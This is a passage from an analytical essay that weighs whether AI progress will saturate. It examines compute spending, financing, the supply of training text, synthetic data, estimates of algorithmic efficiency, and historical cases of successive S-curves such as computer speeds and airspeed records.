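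From the top row to the bottom, spending rises about ten-thousandfold and the wait grows by four to five years, or about a year for each tenfold increase in spending. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that the longer waits would delay this until around 2035.

The five-year delay is larger than the stated rule seems to imply. A tenfold step takes 2.9 years at 2.2-fold annual growth. If the next step takes one year more than that and the step after it two years more, reaching $1 trillion is delayed by a little under three years. In its closing caveat, Epoch AI also gives the slowdown as eight extra months per tenfold step, not a year, and says the true figure could be four months. It is confident only about the direction of the effect.

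Builders can sometimes beat these times. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Developers can also delay the effect by using a larger share of their existing compute for training, which Epoch AI thought could sustain fivefold growth in training runs for another year or two.

Investors in 2026 were less patient than the argument requires. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Neither company slowed down at the $30 billion level, where waits of two to three years should already matter. Spending around $300 billion would be a harder test, because developers would need new chip factories.

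### A bend from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth

While the leading developers sped up, growth in computing capacity across the whole industry had already slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips, the rate was about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation.

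When growth slows from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, the slope on a log plot halves, as it does at the inflection point of a logistic curve. If new capacity had followed a logistic curve that began with sixfold growth, it would have grown 1.7-fold in the year after the inflection point and 1.1-fold in the next. Instead it has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. This looks more like a switch from one exponential to a slower one, as happened to infections in the simulated epidemics with a weak lockdown, than like an approach to a ceiling.

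The slower rate also fits the growth in spending. Capital spending by the five largest cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has grown about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, so the capacity added each year should grow about 2.5-fold annually. If spending stopped growing, that capacity would grow only 1.49-fold a year, even if chips kept improving as fast as before.

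So far, forecasters have raised their spending estimates. Between January and July 2026, Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending that year rose from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). If the higher figure represents 70% growth, the equivalent for 2025 would be about $430 billion. Epoch AI estimates that US investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

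The five companies' cash from operations has grown only about 23% a year, and Epoch AI projected from their filings that capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, the companies would have to raise about 28% of their capital spending from outside one year after the crossover, and 48% after two years. Amazon was already close to the crossover in early 2026, when its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. The Decoder points out that the companies remain profitable and, apart from Oracle, hold large reserves. They could therefore keep increasing their spending after free cash runs out, but they would depend on lenders and shareholders to do so.

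The slowdown in total capacity growth hasn't reached the leading developers because they can take a larger share of the world's chips. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In his illustration, their compute starts at 20% of the world total and grows fourfold a year. Their share reaches 80% within five years if the world total triples each year, and in about three years if it grows only 2.5-fold. Until then, the largest developers' compute can keep growing at a steady rate while the world's supply grows more slowly, so their growth trend doesn't show that a limit is approaching.

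Once they run out of room, fourfold growth would require AI capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. You expects no sudden halt, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years. But he doubts that compute can keep growing at its recent pace beyond the next few years without an economic transformation.

### How soon spending would reach a given share of world output

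You puts AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Suppose it starts at exactly 1% and the world economy grows 5% a year in money terms. If spending grows by a factor s each year, its share of output grows by s/1.05, so the time to reach a share of P per cent is

t = ln P / ln(s/1.05)

| Share of world output | Spending grows 30% a year | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending grows 2.7-fold a year |
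|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 5% | 7.5 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 10.8 years | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 100% | 21.6 years | 9.6 years | 4.9 years |

At the latest growth rate of 70%, AI spending would reach 5% of world output around the start of 2030. Investment of all kinds makes up roughly a quarter of world output, so AI would then account for about a fifth of all investment. AI spending can't exceed world output, so the present growth rate can't last ten years, and the 2.7-fold rate that the leading developers would need once they had used up their headroom can't last five.

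Nobody knows what share of output is the real limit on spending, but the date when spending would reach it doesn't depend much on the answer. If a critic puts the limit at 2% and a defender puts it at 10%, their dates differ by only 3.4 years. Spending could also slow gradually as it nears the limit. If its share of output followed a logistic curve towards 5%, the curve would pass its inflection point in about 2.3 years, when spending would be growing at about 40% a year instead of 70%.

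### Whether revenue can raise the limit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that continued growth in AI's inputs is technically feasible until around 2030. This agrees with Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, with later chip and power figures, and with the arithmetic above, in which spending that grows 70% a year would not reach 5% of world output until about 2030. But someone must also be willing to pay for that growth, and the case that developers will find the money depends on revenue.

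The boldest version of that case is in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. The world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so if AI could replace much of that labour, investing trillions to capture part of that sum would make sense. Economic growth would also speed up, so a given amount of spending would be a smaller share of output. This argument removes the ceiling on spending only if AI becomes able to do most work, which is close to what the forecast is meant to establish.

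A more modest version of the argument relies on what lenders have already done. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the financing of a $50 billion construction plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before revenue rose sharply. By May 2026, annualised revenue exceeded $47 billion. The study's author, Campbell Hutcheson, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

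The largest loan deal, for $34.5 billion, pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of it, and the main guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, pays 8.5%, and is repaid last. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. They didn't wait for returns, as they would have under the lead-time argument, but they kept the option of committing the money in pieces.

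Some people in the industry see money as a tighter limit than computing power. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies, called capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck and cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028, using the Anthropic deal as a model. At that price, this would cost about $1 trillion, roughly twenty times what lenders have committed to Anthropic's plan.

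Rising revenue would make deals of that size easier, and Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in five months. But the loans and the guarantees both depend on the AI boom continuing. If AI revenue fell short, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the Anthropic deal while demand for its chips was also falling.

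## Limits on data and algorithmic efficiency

With enough money and time, developers can get more chips and power stations, but they can't buy a second internet's worth of training data, which is why Hartmann's case for an early end to exponential progress depended so heavily on data. Algorithmic efficiency, the remaining input, has no stock that anyone can count, and much of its measured growth may depend on growth in compute.

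### How much human text is left

The argument that text will run out comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024). The paper estimates how much text people have published online and how fast training sets are growing, and uses these to work out when a single training run would use all of that text. It counts text in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, each worth about 0.8 of an English word.

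"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the paper puts the median at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It estimates that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. But models also learn something from rereading text, which the paper treats as multiplying the supply by three to five, so the two adjustments roughly cancel. It expects the stock to grow by at most 10% a year and puts the usable supply in 2028 at about 400 trillion tokens.

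Demand grows much faster. Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest disclosed by 2024 was the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. At that pace, growing from 15 trillion to 400 trillion tokens takes 3.7 years. Villalobos and colleagues average this trend with a second projection based on compute, and the combined curve reaches the supply in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

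The compute projection uses the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which the best use of a given amount of compute is a model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a run of C operations needs this many tokens:

D = √(20C / 6)

The recommended amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs only ten times as much text. Under this rule, training on 400 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training run, the largest known. If training compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes 3.3 years. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this practice would exhaust the supply of text about a year sooner.

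The crossing date is much less uncertain than the size of the stock. The 95% interval for the indexed web spans a factor of 16, but at 2.4-fold yearly growth this shifts the crossing by only about three years. Hartmann's guess that one more order of magnitude of text remained was also not far off, since 400 trillion is about 1.4 orders of magnitude above 15 trillion.

According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), limited text is already reducing the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The essay argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good text, but that new training methods kept up the overall pace. If so, the gains from one input have begun to flatten without an obvious slowdown in capability.

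### Substitutes for new text

Repeating text gives limited help, and the 2028 date already accounts for it. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition made up for losing up to 75% of the text budget. The same experiments suggested that repetition could stretch a dataset at most 3 to 15 times, with the high end requiring an inefficient number of passes. Filtering more strictly and repeating the remaining text is also limited. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that training for dozens of passes on a small, excellent dataset gives worse results than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

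Online images and video would extend the supply of training data by about 20 months, even if they were all as useful as text. Villalobos and colleagues put the images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and the video at 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed web would raise the raw stock about fourfold, and training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the increase in that time. Private posts and messages might delay the bottleneck by a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and rival companies hold them in separate collections. Scientific data such as genomes could be far larger, though it is unclear how much a language model would learn from it. Paying people to write would barely help, since ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

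AI-generated text is plentiful, but its quality is a problem for training. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is close to the estimated number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that most public web datasets draw on. When researchers repeatedly trained models on model output, the results became more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduced the problem. According to Forethought's 2026 essay, purely synthetic data still often does worse than a mixture containing some human writing.

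Synthetic data works best when a stronger model produces it for a weaker one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, while using 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but the stronger model has to be trained first, so its success is weak evidence that synthetic text can raise the highest level. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they consider its value a crucial open question. They write that if its gains are limited, the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall.

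The evidence is stronger where a computer can check the answers. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to prove geometry theorems from synthetic data alone. Developers now apply the same idea to language models through practice environments, simulated tasks with automatic scoring. For example, a model might try to fix software, and a set of tests checks whether it succeeded. The model's attempts become its training data, so the supply of data no longer depends on how much people have written.

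AI companies take limits on data seriously and spend heavily to overcome them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. But someone has to build each environment, and Forethought reports that what models learn in one still transfers only modestly to other work. Automating AI research might therefore require environments for most parts of the job, including research taste, for which little data exists.

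Practice environments may also become harder to improve as models get better. Developers currently improve them by drawing on what skilled people know, for example by recording an expert at work or asking a model to rebuild software that engineers have written. Once models surpass the best people, developers will have to construct better examples themselves. Forethought expects this to slow progress once but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Forethought also acknowledges that data in many fields has been approaching the level of top experts for some time. If progress hasn't slowed in those fields, the effect is probably small.

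The evidence for premise 3, that AI's inputs are near their limits, is therefore strong for human text but weak for data in general. The dispute over premise 4 includes how much reinforcement learning in these environments has added.

### Four estimates of algorithmic progress

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, or fell almost threefold a year. Later estimates of the yearly reduction are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 6 times, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimated 16 to 60 times. A 2026 Epoch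 AI essay gives a best guess of about 10 times.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute needed to predict text equally well | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute needed for the same score on a scale combining 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | Compute for all stages of training, including later training in reasoning | 10× | 2× to 50× |
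| MIRI | Compute that later developers need to match a level someone has already reached | 16× to 57× | 2× to 200× |

MIRI gives a range around an overall guess of 20 times. Epoch AI recalculated the 2024 study's range with newer data and got 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models made it possible to separate the two. Within each generation, Meta trained four models of different sizes by the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),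 or about 6.

Dividing by k makes the result sensitive to the value of k. The first two LLaMA generations imply efficiency gains of 5x and 4x a year. The third, with a k of 0.12, implies 20x, because if compute added less capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The formula also implies that if compute stopped growing, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year. The best models had been gaining 0.55 points a year, so slightly over half of the progress would continue. This assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which Ho, Denain and colleagues say they lacked the data to test.

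MIRI's figure instead measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level on an index of ten benchmarks has fallen. For each level, Aaron Scher, who did the analysis, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate the rate of decline. The yearly reduction ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across levels, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold.

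*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* appeared in full on the forum LessWrong, where a critic objected that the result depended largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had both used unusually large amounts of compute for their capabilities. Scher removed the two models and got estimates of 16× and 44× per year. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought a method with such scattered results was unreliable. The critic nevertheless forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold within a year.

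Fast catch-up doesn't imply equally fast progress at the frontier, because a follower can distil the leader's model and knows that the target is reachable, while the leader has neither advantage. MIRI's figure therefore matters most for how quickly abilities spread, while forecasts of superintelligence depend on how much algorithmic improvements add to the largest training runs.

The wide range of estimates also makes a slowdown hard to detect. Epoch AI notes that the error bars on published estimates of pretraining efficiency gains run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. A slowdown from threefold to twofold annual gains, which would remove more than a third of the slope on a log plot, could go unnoticed for years. Several estimates do cluster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving time with a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that implies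 6 months, and a study of falling prices that implies 7½. But because these figures measure different things, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three measurements of the same quantity would be.

### How much of the progress is better data

"Algorithmic progress" usually covers every saving in compute, including savings from better training text. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of this progress came from data, as developers moved over the previous few years from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. He also saw signs that new algorithms had begun to contribute more, citing changes to network design at DeepSeek and Google and a new training method called Muon.

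Patel and Han took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing only the text, from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one, cut the compute needed by a factor of 12. Changing only the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

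These experiments used about a fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest known run, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds at full size. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one can absorb almost everything and still learn from the good parts. They also think compute savings understate the value of better recipes, because the recipes mainly keep very large runs from failing.

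Still, the result matters for the saturation argument because most of the datasets compared were selected from the same archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed archive can't keep improving efficiency forever. If much of the trend in algorithmic efficiency came from selection, the trend is partly another way of using up the stock of text and shouldn't count as a fully independent input.

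### Gains that depend on the scale of training

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. The figures here are from the paper's 2026 revision.

They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component from a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same error. They did this for a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and varied five components:

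- the activation function, which shapes each unit's output
- the way the model encodes word positions
- normalization, which keeps internal values in a stable range
- the schedule for the learning rate
- the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters

Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from the move to the Transformer, gave a predicted gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for three innovations that the experiments hadn't covered raised the total to about 76 times, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

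One study trained three kinds of model, each at a series of sizes up to 20 or 30 million parameters. They were an LSTM, a modern Transformer and a "retro" Transformer without the main improvements since 2017. The error of the two Transformers fell at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the later improvements saved a roughly constant proportion of compute. The LSTM's error fell more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

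This kind of widening gap follows from the scaling laws. Suppose the LSTM's error falls as 1/C^p and the Transformer's as 1/C^q, with q larger than p. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the compute each needs, is proportional to C^(q/p − 1), so it grows with compute even without new ideas.

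Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute that the long-run trend gives for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer replaces LSTM | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| All the others | 2.6× | 12% | No |
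| Total | 3,360× | 100% | |

The Chinchilla rule balances model size and training text better than earlier practice, which followed the scaling laws OpenAI published in 2020 and used too little text for the size of the model. That mistake reduces efficiency more in larger runs. The total efficiency gain of 3,360 times works out at 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in the 2024 study. Better data or untested innovations might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap.

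If they are right, the measured efficiency gain depends on which older method serves as the baseline. They calculate that a series of Transformers trained with budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would appear to gain about 63% in efficiency each year compared with an LSTM, but nothing compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Slower compute growth would therefore slow measured algorithmic progress too. A 63% gain for each 4.1-fold increase in compute means efficiency grows roughly as the 0.35th power of compute. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as it would if spending on chips rose no faster than the economy and run lengths stopped growing, the yearly gain would drop from 63% to 12%. Forecasts that multiply three separate growth rates to get effective compute omit this link. In the ten-year calculation by Genewein and colleagues, for example, the algorithmic factor would also be lower if investment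 stopped growing.

The weak point is the extrapolation, since the 2023 figures extend the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. The largest training runs in the experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain. They add that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

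Recent progress also fits the theory poorly. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its essay although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning or any innovation after 2023, and they ran no experiments on data. Forethought's essay considers a milder version of the theory, in which holding training compute constant would roughly halve the rate of algorithmic progress. The evidence so far suggests that a compute slowdown would reduce algorithmic progress, but estimates of how much are less certain.

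### Why ideas can get harder to find without running out

Compute may also limit algorithmic progress, because developers often need a lot of it to test ideas. A researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has said that many improvements look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that an innovation that helps only in large runs may look worthless in small ones.

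Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation that carries over to AI research:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually less than 1, because twice as many experiments don't yield twice as many useful results. The exponent β is how quickly research gets harder as efficiency improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

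(dA/dt)/A = c · E^λ / A^β

If β is positive, every gain in efficiency (A) lowers the growth rate that a given amount of experimental compute (E) can sustain. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements early, and later ones require more work. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β.

Suppose efficiency has been growing threefold a year while experimental compute has grown fourfold, as training compute has. Steady growth at those rates requires λ/β to be ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79. With β set to 1, the table shows efficiency over time, starting from 1, if the growth of experimental compute changes today.

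| Years from now | Experimental compute still grows 4× a year | It grows 1.4× a year | It stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 243 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 56 | 12 |

The equation sets no upper limit on efficiency. Even with constant experimental compute, efficiency keeps rising by about the same absolute amount each year, but its yearly growth factor falls from 3 to about 1.1 within a decade. On a log plot, this would look much like an S-curve approaching its limit. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress slows to a steady exponential of about 1.3-fold a year.

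The past trend isn't enough to estimate how sharp the slowdown would be. As long as efficiency and experimental compute both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, and many pairs of values have the same ratio. If β were 0.25 instead of 1, with λ reduced in proportion, ten years of constant experimental compute would raise efficiency 197-fold instead of 12-fold.

The equation may also leave out an important source of efficiency gains, larger training runs themselves. According to Epoch AI, some models of this kind include only research effort and others combine it with experimental compute, but it knows of none that includes larger training runs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, these models attribute to research effort gains that came from larger runs. The return on research effort would then be lower than the models suggest, which matters for whether AI systems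 doing the research could speed it up.

### Whether efficiency has a known limit

Some computing tasks have a proven minimum amount of work. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average. BubbleSort needs about 500 billion and QuickSort about 25 million. In Hartmann's example of sorting, nearly all the gains came early because computer scientists had come close to the minimum by 1959.

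Other fields show a similar slowdown. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traced families of algorithms across computer science and found that researchers improved 34% of the known families during the 1970s, a share that fell in later decades. This may be because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical best, or because researchers had already found the easy improvements. In the second case, progress slows even when algorithms are still far from their theoretical best.

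None of the main studies of algorithmic efficiency estimates the minimum compute needed to train a language model. Physical limits on the energy each calculation needs apply to chips, not to the number of calculations that learning requires. A model's prediction error does have a floor, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Gundlach and colleagues put this floor at 1.9 on their scale and subtract it before fitting their curves. Their estimate covers how good predictions can get, but not how little compute could produce them.

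Human learning offers a rough comparison for data, though not for compute. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. Llama 3 was trained on about 12 trillion, roughly 55,000 times as many. The comparison overstates how much developers could expect to cut training data, because people also learn from sight, touch and practice, and evolution prepared their brains for learning. But the gap makes it hard to argue that today's methods already use close to the least data that learning requires.

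## New methods taking over as old ones flatten

Premise 4 is that no new method will take over in time. Defenders of extrapolation reply that AI progress can continue after one input runs short if developers switch to a method that relies on something else. They say a long exponential can be the envelope, or outer edge, of a series of S-curves. Each method flattens, but a better one overtakes it, so the flattening of one method doesn't predict that overall progress will flatten.

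### The arithmetic of an envelope

Suppose three methods each grow tenfold a year at first. Method A levels off at 100, B at 1,000 and C at 10,000, and they reach half their ceilings in years 2, 4 and 6.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best available | Growth of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | |
| 2 | 50 | 9.9 | 1 | 50 | 5.5× |
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 10 | 91 | 1.8× |
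| 4 | 99 | 500 | 99 | 500 | 5.5× |
| 5 | 100 | 909 | 909 | 909 | 1.8× |
| 6 | 100 | 990 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.5× |
| 7 | 100 | 999 | 9,091 | 9,091 | 1.8× |

The best available result grows tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year on average. On a log plot it climbs in shallow steps around a straight line. A critic who studied method A in year 3 could correctly conclude that it had nearly finished improving, but would be wrong to expect little progress in year 4. One year earlier, method B had been only a fifth as good as A.

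If each ceiling is m times higher than the last, and each method arrives τ years after the one before, the record grows on average by a yearly factor of

m^(1/τ)

This formula depends on how often new methods arrive and how much higher their ceilings are, not on how fast each method grows. If the gap between methods stretched from two years to four, yearly growth would fall from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold, and if nobody invented a method D, the record would stop at 10,000. The envelope argument therefore needs its own extrapolation, that new methods will keep arriving about as often and raising the ceiling by about the same factor. Without new methods, growth fades, as in Ge and colleagues' theorem on products of S-curves.

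### Foster, Christensen and Kurzweil

The idea comes from business strategy. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised it in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies had spent improving it. Gains came slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, however much they spent. Makers of tyre cord, for example, moved from cotton to rayon, then to nylon and to polyester. Foster advised managers to estimate the limit of their technology and switch before they reached it, because newcomers often profit most from the next technology.

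Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School examined this advice in 1992, using the history of the disk-drive industry. Individual components did follow S-curves, but they flattened at different points for different firms. Some firms got far more out of an old component than rivals who had given up on it. Christensen concluded that progress may slow because firms expect a technology to mature and stop trying to improve it. Companies that switched early to new components gained no advantage over those that kept improving old ones. His finding weakens one kind of evidence for saturation in AI, because a method can appear to flatten when developers have moved their chips and researchers elsewhere.

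In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil turned a pattern in particular industries into a general law. He argued that each paradigm grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and that a change of approach then lets the growth continue. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, he calls the result a "cascade" of S-curves and suggests that the next one tends to arrive in time because the pressure to find a new method grows as the limits of the old one become apparent. Many computer scientists held a similar view by then. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, credits the industry with a century of doubling by "inventing its way around each successive barrier".

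Pressure explains why people search for a successor to a flattening method, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one. Kurzweil's evidence that they will is historical and comes mostly from computing.

### From relays to integrated circuits

Kurzweil plotted the inflation-adjusted computing speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

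Some of the transitions were abrupt. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer from 1944, did about three additions a second. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes and began running at the end of 1945, did 5,000. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep a vacuum inside them, transistors took over.

Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing would keep improving anyway. Performance per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but its growth hasn't kept accelerating. Doubling every year from 2001 would have multiplied it about 34 million times by 2026. At the 1.5-fold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues report for the past six decades, the gain is about 25,000-fold, or 1,300 times less. His record therefore supports a long exponential made of successive methods, but not the accelerating growth that he thought more important.

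### The end of rising clock speeds

One part of Kurzweil's argument failed within a few years. He wrote that smaller transistors also ran faster, so each doubling in their number quadrupled computing power. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose from 5 million in Intel's 8086 of 1978 to 3.8 billion in its Pentium 4 of 2004, or 29% a year. At that rate, today's processors would run at about 1,000 billion cycles a second, but the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 billion.

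The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds for each volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. When engineers made transistors smaller by a factor k, they could divide both C and V by k and multiply f by k. Each transistor then used 1/k² of the power and took up 1/k² of the area, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter per square millimetre. By about 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. With V fixed, the same shrinking leaves the power of each transistor unchanged, and the heat per square millimetre rises by k².

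Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on one chip. This let total computing power keep rising, but only programs that can split their work into parallel parts benefit fully. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n processors, the speed-up is

1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

When 95% of the work can run in parallel, 100 processors speed it up about 17 times, and no number of processors can speed it up more than 20 times. Single-processor performance improved by about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to 2003, according to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*. By the late 2010s it was improving by less than 5% a year.

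Whether a successor arrived therefore depends on what one measures. For software that works through one step at a time, the old trend ended and nothing fully replaced it. Parallel designs worked very well for training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplications that chips can do at the same time. One such design, Nvidia's GB300, achieved a 200-fold gain over the P100 in nine years. Defenders of extrapolation who cite computing hardware as an example of unbroken progress are using a measure on which a successor did arrive.

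### Airspeed records

The official airspeed record rose in two long stretches and then stopped rising. A French racing monoplane with a piston engine set the record at 204 km/h in 1913, and a German Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in April 1939. This was close to the limit for propellers, whose blades lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. The fastest piston-engined aircraft since then have reached only about 855 km/h.

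The first jet aircraft flew four months after the 1939 record, and it was slower than the propeller-driven Messerschmitt that set it. By November 1945 a British jet had reached 976 km/h, and in 1976 the American SR-71 spy plane set the present record of 3,530 km/h. Extending the trend of the 26 years before 1939, about 5% a year, would have given a forecast of 2,790 km/h for 1965. The actual record that year was 3,332 km/h. A forecast in 1939 that progress must end because propellers were near their limit would have been badly wrong.

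The same method failed after 1976. The airspeed record grew 4.6% a year from 1913 to 1976, and another 50 years at that rate would have taken it to about 34,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. The record has not changed since 1976. Astral Codex Ten describes the history as three or four generations of engine, each reaching its limits before a better one replaced it, until nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build another.

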